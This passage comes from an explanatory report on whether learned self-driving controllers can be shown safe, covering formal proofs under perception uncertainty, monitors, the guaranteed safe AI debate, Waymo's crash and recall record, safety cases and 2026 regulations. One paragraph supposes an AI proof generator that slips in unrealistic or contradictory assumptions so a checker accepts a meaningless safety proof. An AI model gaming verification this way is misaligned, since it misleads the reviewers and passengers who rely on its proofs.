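Verifiers don't detect when a specification is too lenient, and training can make the problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks safety may stop doing so once a system is optimised for it. For example, a car trained only to avoid hitting things in front of it might learn to brake so sharply that the cars behind run into it.

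### Proofs with camera images

Many of the closed-loop proofs described earlier assume the controller receives the machine's true state, but a real car has only an estimate. Two projects from 2025 tried to include this estimation in the proof.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, put limits on the estimate's errors. They studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The method has four steps:

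1. Run the network on simulated runway images and record its errors.
2. Choose limits that cover a given share of those errors.
3. Imagine an adversary who picks the worst error within the limits at every moment.
4. Calculate all the starting states from which the adversary could force the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

An aircraft that starts anywhere else is safe despite any errors within the limits. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, the proof succeeded with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. It failed at 99.7%, but succeeded again with different settings for the steering formula.

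This search for the worst case can find dangers that random testing misses. In a second study, on a rover that navigates around obstacles, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many of the states that the method identified as unsafe.

The guarantee for the aircraft applies only if the equations of motion are accurate and the errors stay within the limits. Some errors recorded in the simulator exceeded those limits, and with the original steering settings, the proof fails if it has to allow for all of them. If the camera takes ten images a second and 0.32% of them independently produce errors outside the limits, almost half of all 20-second runs will contain at least one such error. A single large error probably won't push the aircraft off the runway, but consecutive images are similar, so large errors may come in groups.

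Lin and colleagues note that engineers can always widen the limits to include every error, though this makes the result more conservative. That might work for an aircraft's position on a runway, but it doesn't work for a car whose detector misses an overturned lorry completely. To allow for that error, the proof would have to assume that an unseen obstacle could be directly ahead at any moment, so the car could never move.

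*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the images themselves in the verification. As in the CLIPPER experiments, an image generator replaces the camera. The generator takes the vehicle's position and heading, and ten random numbers that represent variations such as lighting and road texture. For one starting state and all values of the random numbers, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds where the vehicle could go over the next K steps and checks that it stays in its lane.

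They repeat this for N randomly drawn starting states. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ,

probability of staying safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. Even if all of them passed, the formula would guarantee only about 97% safety at 95% confidence, while the formula for a test without failures would give 99.85%.

They tried the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real one-tenth-scale car. Their training method produced controllers with much higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods. Each guarantee is conditional on the following:

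- The equations of motion are correct.
- The starting states in use follow the same distribution as the sample.
- Every real image is within a distance ε of some image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading.
- The guarantee covers only K steps.

The assumption about images is the hardest to check. No collection of photographs can confirm it, because it covers every image the camera could ever take, and a single counterexample would disprove it. Ma and colleagues write that meeting it in practice requires enough training data and a flexible enough generator. They trained their generators on 20,000 images from each simulator and adapted one to the model car with 400 photographs. If engineers make ε large enough to cover scenes missing from those images, such as an overturned lorry, the bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

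The images were also only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. In both projects, the evidence about perception comes from a sample of images, which can miss rare scenes just as road testing can.

### Friction and other people

A proof also needs limits on how the car and its surroundings can behave. Engineers can assume that the road has low grip, as they can for the braking guard.

Limits on human behaviour are harder to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest instead specifying a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and proving the car safe for all of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this when it assumes only that the car in front brakes no harder than B. Even that limit can fail, because a car that hits an overturned lorry stops much faster than it could by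 braking.

The set of behaviours that a proof allows for can become too large to be useful. Suppose a person standing one metre from the lane might run into it at 3 metres per second. They could be in front of the car in a third of a second, but its brakes take half a second to respond. No proof can then show that the car will pass without touching them, however slowly it drives. If engineers want the car to use ordinary streets, they have to assume that people on the pavement will stay there. People almost always do, but when they don't, the result can be one of the accidents that the proof was supposed to rule out.

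People's behaviour can also change after release. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to sharing the road with them. A limit based on today's traffic could then fail even if the car stayed the same.

### Recognising that the proof no longer applies

If a proof covers only dry motorways in daylight, the car has to detect rain. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the proof's assumptions while the car drives. When an assumption fails, a backup system takes over that relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings and has to satisfy fewer safety rules.

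Some limits are easy to monitor, such as the time of day or the car's position on a map. For others, the monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements. If the model assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car's speed should fall by 0.6 metres per second every tenth of a second. On a wet road it might fall by only 0.3. The monitor could detect this quickly, but only once the car is braking, which may be too late.

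To catch unfamiliar scenes, out-of-distribution detection software typically scores how much each image differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because the score measures difference rather than danger, the software might raise an alarm for a harmless bright pink car and miss an overturned lorry whose white roof looks like the pale sky in thousands of training images.

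The threshold also has to allow for how many images a car processes. At ten images a second, a false alarm on one image in 10,000 means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Engineers could require, say, five alarms in a row, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in the half-second that five images take.

Testing the detector raises the problem of rare events again. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one departure in 1,000, testers need to see it catch about 3,000 departures in a row, sampled as they would occur in use. Staged tests can cover only the kinds of departure that someone has thought of, such as fog and snow.

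### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their general approach guaranteed safe AI. It combines a specification and a verifier with a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The approach is meant for advanced AI systems of all kinds, and driving is one of their examples. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are even more confident, writing in *Provably Safe Systems* that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

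Critics reply that any proof about the physical world is a proof about an approximation of it, and that cars and drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash. Some of the sharpest disagreements are about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse to run without a proof of safety. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

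*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Ammann argues that dangerous viruses could likewise be ruled out without simulating a body, by rejecting every virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider defence system built on this check is beyond current capabilities.

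Ammann is right that a model can be useful without being exact. Reachability tools already rely on this when they make each set of states slightly too large. But engineers still need a model loose enough to be true and tight enough to prove something useful, and there may be no such model of the person beside the road. Ammann says that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, yet also lists autonomous vehicles among its current or near-term uses. These statements are compatible if the proof covers the car's braking and planned path but relies on assumptions about pedestrians, though many passengers would expect more from a car with "guaranteed" safety.

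Martinez Suñe objects that critics wrongly describe the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, when it aims for a risk that engineers can quantify. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to include doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε, the chance of a model error at each decision, is one in a million, the proof guarantees a safe hour of driving with a probability of about 96.5%. To guarantee a failure rate no higher than the death rate with human drivers, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, ε would have to be about 8 × 10⁻¹². The car may do better than the guarantee, since a model error need not cause a crash. But somebody still has to show that ε is that small, which is as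 hard as measuring the failure rates that Butler and Finelli considered.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can monitor an assumption that is written down. Road testing needs fewer assumptions about physics, though. A tester who drives a million miles doesn't need an equation for the tyres, but does need grounds for thinking that future roads and traffic will be similar to those in the test.

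Another of their arguments doesn't apply to cars. They suggest that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. A car can kill someone without planning anything, so the danger it poses isn't evidence that anyone can model a street accurately enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. They propose extending the proofs to the chips and sensors, with devices that reveal tampering. This would remove some assumptions about the machine, but the proofs would still depend on assumptions about the environment where it operates.

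Ammann's further defence is a monitor that switches to a more cautious system when observations don't match the model. A commenter on the reply objects that such monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one of the engineering, because a conditional proof is more useful when something checks its conditions.

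### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of building a provably safe program into four tasks: finding a suitable algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest and expected AI to take them over. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

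Proofs have since become much easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that AI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one library in 2020, and another system 82.6% in 2022. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. Nobody has to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small, separate program can check it. Projects like the proof of the seL4 kernel could become much cheaper.

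For controllers, this should help most with theorems about physics and ordinary code, such as the motorway theorem proved in KeYmaera X or the correctness of a guard. It helps less when the controller doesn't meet its specification. Both motorway networks violated theirs, so a better prover could only have found the counterexamples sooner.

Proofs that take less work to produce are also easiest to use where specifications are simple. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large programme on AI and formal verification, which Ammann directs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) described moving the programme away from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems. By May 2026 the programme's first target was cybersecurity, with physical systems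 to follow. The programme's stated reasons were faster AI progress and a lower chance of international agreement, so the change is not evidence that physical modelling had failed.

Ammann, setting out the programme's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose and criticise specifications, and produce situations in which two versions give different verdicts. Engineers might then see the red-light case before release and decide which version they want.

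This could make specifications less work to write and help engineers notice omissions, but specifications would still be harder to check than proofs. A proof checker compares a program with its specification, but it can't check the specification in the same way because it has no formal statement of what people want. AI also can't deduce the grip of a particular road from mathematics alone, because somebody or something has to measure it.

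Bad assumptions could become harder to notice as AI makes proofs easier to produce. An AI system told to prove a car safe might add the assumption that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. The checker would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If two assumptions contradict each other, the AI could prove anything, including that the car can safely accelerate towards a wall. A reviewer would have to read the assumptions to find these mistakes, and AI can produce proofs much faster than people can read them.

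## Whether driving experience shrinks the long tail

Nobody can write down every assumption about a street in advance, so some engineers rely more on driving experience. They expect the long tail to shrink as developers fix the problems a fleet encounters. Critics expect each new city and each larger fleet to bring new problems. The best evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis, because no other large operator has published both its driverless mileage and its crashes.

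### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance, whoever was at fault. The first three rows below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

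| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injury, at a junction between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injury, when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

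The human figures come from police records and from estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo makes several adjustments:

- It leaves out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.
- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, since both drivers' miles are in the total.
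- For the "any injury" category, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human rate to match.

The last adjustment matters most for injury crashes. Without it, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%.

The serious-injury figure has no such correction, but it is based on only three crashes. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. More than half of the 58 expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the human rate is nearly four times that of Phoenix. If the true human rate in San Francisco were half as high, the reduction would still be 93%.

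Waymo's count of serious crashes may be missing a few. Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms its severity, and marks the severity "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive in time. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, lists the SUV driver's injuries as serious. But Waymo's published rates imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, presumably an earlier death in Tempe, so the Scottsdale crash was probably left out. Even if the total were six instead of three, it would be 90% lower than expected.

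Waymo's cars are therefore much less likely than human-driven ones to be in an injury crash on these streets. The result does not apply to freeways or snow. Waymo says none of its five areas gets appreciable snowfall, and that it can't adjust for the time of day because nobody records how far people drive at each hour. Quartz reports that analysts have raised another limit, that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

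The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven ones from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

None of this measures a learned controller on its own. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in uncommon situations, so people deal with part of the long tail. The software also changed repeatedly over those 271.3 million miles.

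### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024, when the cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

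The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The San Francisco estimates evidently depend on which crashes researchers count and which human crash rate they use for comparison. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies aren't required to report. IIHS president David Harkey said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

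The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines the causes of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, based on Waymo's reports. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user ran into a Waymo in some other way. These descriptions are Waymo's, but they fit the table above, where rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

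Waymo cars that may have contributed to a crash had usually stopped in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Waymo's comparison excludes that crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo has a good reason for requiring contact, since police records leave out human drivers whose cars nobody touched. But a robotaxi that stops where no person would can cause crashes that neither side of the comparison includes.

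### The record on deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A rough test is still possible, since federal crash reports show two fatal crashes within the 271.3 million miles:

- In January 2025, an empty Waymo was standing in a queue in San Francisco when an SUV travelling at extreme speed hit the car behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo. A person in one of the vehicles died, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing.
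- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe rode into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. The motorcyclist fell into the next lane, where another car hit him or her and drove on, as a second filing copied by Platform Aeronaut describes.

To see what two fatal crashes allow, let λ be the true rate of fatal crashes per mile, m the miles driven and k the number of fatal crashes. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing this well or better:

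Σ e^(−λm)(λm)^i / i! = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

With no fatal crashes, this reduces to the formula for a clean run.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, but their requirement was for miles without a death. The upper bound of 2.32 is well above the American death rates of 1.09 in 2013 and 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, the expected number of deaths over this distance is three or four. A fleet five times safer would still have about a one-in-six chance of at least two deaths. The record on deaths therefore can't show whether the fleet is no safer than average or far safer.

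The national rate is also only a rough comparison. It divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so when a collision between two cars kills one person, it counts one death but both cars' miles. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, which makes Waymo look worse. But the national rate also covers fast rural roads, freeways and motorcycles, and an empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be killed, both of which make Waymo look better. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

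Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would require limiting the human rate in the same way, so both figures would fall. The bound for Waymo would drop to 1.10, since the company says its cars caused none of the deaths.

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 470 million miles to bring the bound below 1.34. It drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach that total around the middle of 2027 if there were no more deaths. Each further death would add about 110 million miles to the total needed.

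### Failures that appeared as the fleet grew

Most of Waymo's crashes begin with someone else's mistake, so they reveal little about situations its software can't handle. Recalls and investigations are more informative. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) listed 22 incidents, with no injuries, in a fleet of about 444 cars. By June 2026 the fleet was almost nine times as large.

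American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out, so engineers could easily foresee this case. Waymo's cars still drove past such buses repeatedly in Austin, and neither of two fixes seems to have fully solved the problem. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous tracking site and therefore a weak source, records a software update in November 2025 that failed to end the violations, then a recall in December. (A recall of this type usually means another software update.) The incidents continued after the recall, according to the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins. The city's log for 2026 listed two more failures to stop for school buses among its first 31 incidents, according to the Dallas Observer (2026), but the log covers all operators.

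In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the outage caused a surge of requests. Power cuts are foreseeable, but a test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because the failure came from many cars asking at once. A fix is hard to check until another large outage happens. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes gridlock around the Fourth of July fireworks, another occasion when one disruption affected many cars.

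In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The software had detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all the affected cars had already received an interim remedy. Later that month, Waymo still paused its service in Dallas, Houston, Atlanta and San Antonio because of heavy rain and flooding, according to *Dallas didn't volunteer to be Waymo's test track* (2026) by Witherite, a lawyer who opposes testing the cars in Dallas. The pause suggests that the interim remedy was not enough.

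In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Roadworks are among the most predictable hazards. Waymo also suspended freeway driving (The Next Web, *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*). The suspension prevents a repeat but doesn't show that the cars can now recognise a closed ramp.

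**Emergency vehicles.** A Waymo blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and The Next Web reports that NHTSA found a "clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with first responders. Hawkins, citing a recording obtained by Wired, writes that emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA that Waymo was "backsliding", with cars "freezing" in front of fire stations. If they are right, an old problem has returned. But they gave no rate per mile, and a larger fleet will block more fire engines even if each car behaves as before. Such incidents rarely appear in crash data, even when they delay an ambulance.

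In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo says that the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a person could have. The federal crash investigators' preliminary account, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the collision inside a school zone, but Understanding AI places it 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit. It is easy to foresee that children may run into the road near a school, but one collision isn't enough to tell whether the car was driving too fast for the place.

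These hazards are familiar, and most would appear in a driving manual. Testers could have foreseen them and staged them before release. The difficulty seems to be that each hazard can take many forms. When a Waymo ran a red light in Dallas, the company said the signal was "heavily dimmed", according to Witherite. Listing "red light" as a hazard would not have helped testers anticipate a dimmed one.

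### One rare event in three versions

In 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

This kind of crash sounds like something that would never happen twice. But in August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had noticed him earlier and slowed from 24 to 5 miles per hour. It stopped as soon as he struck its side, and the police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. The man died. (His death came after the period covered by Waymo's data, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas.)

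Waymo's car stayed where it was, as the Cruise car should have done. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's engineers studied the Cruise crash and made their cars more cautious about moving after a collision. If so, one rare event improved the response to a similar one three years later.

The same caution may also cause harm. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but rolled onto his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. A rule against moving after a crash can remove one hazard and create another, a possibility that the earlier calculation for cars with ten or 10,000 hazards left out.

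### A fleet that stopped all at once

The only other operator with comparable mileage is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. It announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. Understanding AI reports that the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and quotes the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover as saying that censors remove posts about the cars' problems. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

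In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The mileage formulas assume that miles are independent, but when cars share a server and a software version, one fault can stop the whole fleet. Good results over 118 million miles gave little warning of a failure that involved all the cars at once.

### Whether surprises are becoming rarer

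Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet difficult situations, such as people stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled these situations badly. Its record in newer cities supports this. In Atlanta, its cars had about 7 injury crashes in their first 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. This 87% reduction is larger than the one in Phoenix, where Waymo has driven more than ten times as far. What the software learned elsewhere about junctions and pedestrians seems to work on streets it hadn't driven before.

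But crashes at junctions are common, so this evidence is not about the long tail. A hazard that kills someone once every 500 million miles would hardly affect any figure Waymo has published.

The trend over time doesn't settle the matter either. Waymo's page also gave figures for the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and subtracting them from the June 2026 figures gives the rates for the miles added since:

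| Waymo crashes per million miles | First 170.7 million miles | Next 100.6 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.28 | 0.33 |

These changes are well within what chance could produce. (The second column also includes some earlier miles from Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to the analysis that spring.) Both sides would predict a flat crash rate, because many of the remaining crashes are other people driving into Waymos, and no amount of experience will stop that altogether. The rate might therefore stay flat even if engineers were steadily removing hazards.

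Some of the growth in recalls, which seems to support the critics, comes from driving more miles. The Next Web quotes an expert at Carnegie Mellon University as saying that "the more they scale, the more edge cases they'll find". Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it would meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every 18 days. A fleet a tenth of the size would meet it about every six months. The larger fleet would therefore generate ten times as many news reports, even if each car was exactly as good as before.

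Expansion also changes which situations arise. Waymo paused service in Texas and Atlanta because of problems with floods, and left the freeways because of problems with closed ramps. More miles on dry streets in Phoenix would not have revealed either problem. Experience can shrink the long tail in the conditions where a fleet already drives, but each extension of the operational design domain adds new rare situations. The two sides may disagree partly because one measures crashes per mile on familiar kinds of road and the other counts problems on new ones.

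On the present evidence, experience generalises well for common hazards. For rare ones the record is mixed, and the school buses count against the hope that one fix will cover a whole family of cases. Four kinds of data would help to settle it:

- **New kinds of failure per million miles.** This is the Good–Turing estimate applied to a real fleet. It should fall if experience generalises, and stay roughly level if the tail is very heavy. The count would have to include incidents without a crash, such as blocked ambulances.
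- **The first million miles in each new city**, compared with older cities in the same months and with the same software. If each new city needs less repair than the last, that favours generalisation.
- **Repeats after a fix, with the number of opportunities.** Two missed school buses mean little without knowing how many the cars met. If they used to pass one stopped bus in every 1,000, it would take about 3,000 correct stops in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.
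- **Staged variations that the developers have not seen**, such as a dimmed traffic light or a ramp closed with unfamiliar barriers. Testers could run these without waiting for them to arise, and a car that had learned the general rule should pass most of them the first time.

Waymo has much of this information and publishes more than its rivals, but its public files cover crashes and miles driven, not near misses or repairs. Koopman writes in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that outsiders have "just the company’s word" for most of the problems that Waymo reports as solved.

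## What evidence should be enough to release a controller

Evidence about a controller is still incomplete when someone has to decide whether to release it. Manufacturers and regulators increasingly combine the available proofs, test results and mileage in a structured argument called a safety case.

### One claim in a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. For the braking car, with invented figures, one branch might run like this:

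1. On dry motorways in daylight, the car hits a stationary obstacle at most once in 50 million miles.
2. Traffic records show that a car meets such an obstacle about once in 50,000 miles, so it may fail to stop for at most one in 1,000.
3. The guard stops the car in time if its code is correct, the brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared, and the detector reports the right distance.
4. A machine-checked proof covers the code, and tests on worn tyres cover the brakes. The detector found 3,000 staged obstacles in a row, which gives 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000.

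Writing the argument out like this shows its gaps. The detector alone may use up the whole allowance of one in 1,000, leaving nothing for a brake fault or an oil patch. The 3,000 obstacles are useful evidence only if they resemble the ones on real motorways. If engineers staged only parked cars and cardboard boxes, they have no evidence about an overturned lorry. The driving network doesn't appear in this branch, which relies on the guard, but it would appear in a branch about needless braking.

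A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. The manufacturer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so its reliability depends heavily on whether an independent reviewer looks for reasons it might be wrong.

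### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, is built around the safety case. Developers must deal with each item in its long lists of hazards and design issues or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also calls for independent assessment, and for measurements in service to check whether the claims in the case are still true. In the example above, the manufacturer would have to keep counting how often the detector misses an obstacle. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum mileage.

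ISO 21448 deals with cars that do something dangerous although nothing has broken, which is the typical way for a learned controller to fail. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A queue of traffic that the car handles in every test | Low sun, in which tests show that the detector misses dark cars |
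| Unknown | An odd trailer that nobody has tested but the car would handle | An overturned lorry that nobody thought of |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They can fix a known hazard or restrict the operational design domain to avoid it, for example by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. They have to search for unknown hazards and then argue that few enough remain. They must make that argument with existing methods, so the standard doesn't solve the problem of the long tail of rare situations.

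ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles. Developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the trained model. They specify what the training and test data must contain, look for gaps in that data, and argue from the results that the model meets its requirements.

The European aviation regulator EASA calls its equivalent "learning assurance". It is meant to replace tracing requirements to code, which doesn't work for a neural network. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that the data represents them, estimate how well the network will perform on new data, and test its stability under small changes. Applicants must also freeze the network before approval. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that replace the pilot.

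Someone can follow all of these documents and still not know whether the car is safe enough, because the documents specify which questions a manufacturer has to answer but mostly leave it to people to judge the answers.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part, and the vote was unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in Japan could sell the same car in Germany. The rules, UN Regulation 185, were not yet in force in early December. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block the regulation.

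The UN regulation requires a manufacturer to make a safety case showing that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report serious events after release.

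The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to adopt them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contains no numerical performance requirements. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", for instance, but the draft sets no acceptable failure rate. Draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they interpret "competent and careful" and doesn't presume that any one approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

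In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for end-to-end systems in the next version. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists Japan's concerns as limited insight into the system's decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and as of May 2026 none of those standards covered how well an automated system drives. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls once cars are on the road. It now plans tests of "behavioral competencies", which the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists at the earliest stage, with a first notice scheduled for October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants final rules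 before the end of President Trump's term and wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

A published test has to be repeatable, so developers can train for it, and a car might stop at every standard red light and still miss a heavily dimmed one. A safety case can cover the dimmed light, but two assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. NHTSA may end up using both published tests and safety cases, since safety cases are also among the proposed topics for its voluntary guidance. It is taking comments on that guidance until July 2027.

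### Adding mileage to prior confidence

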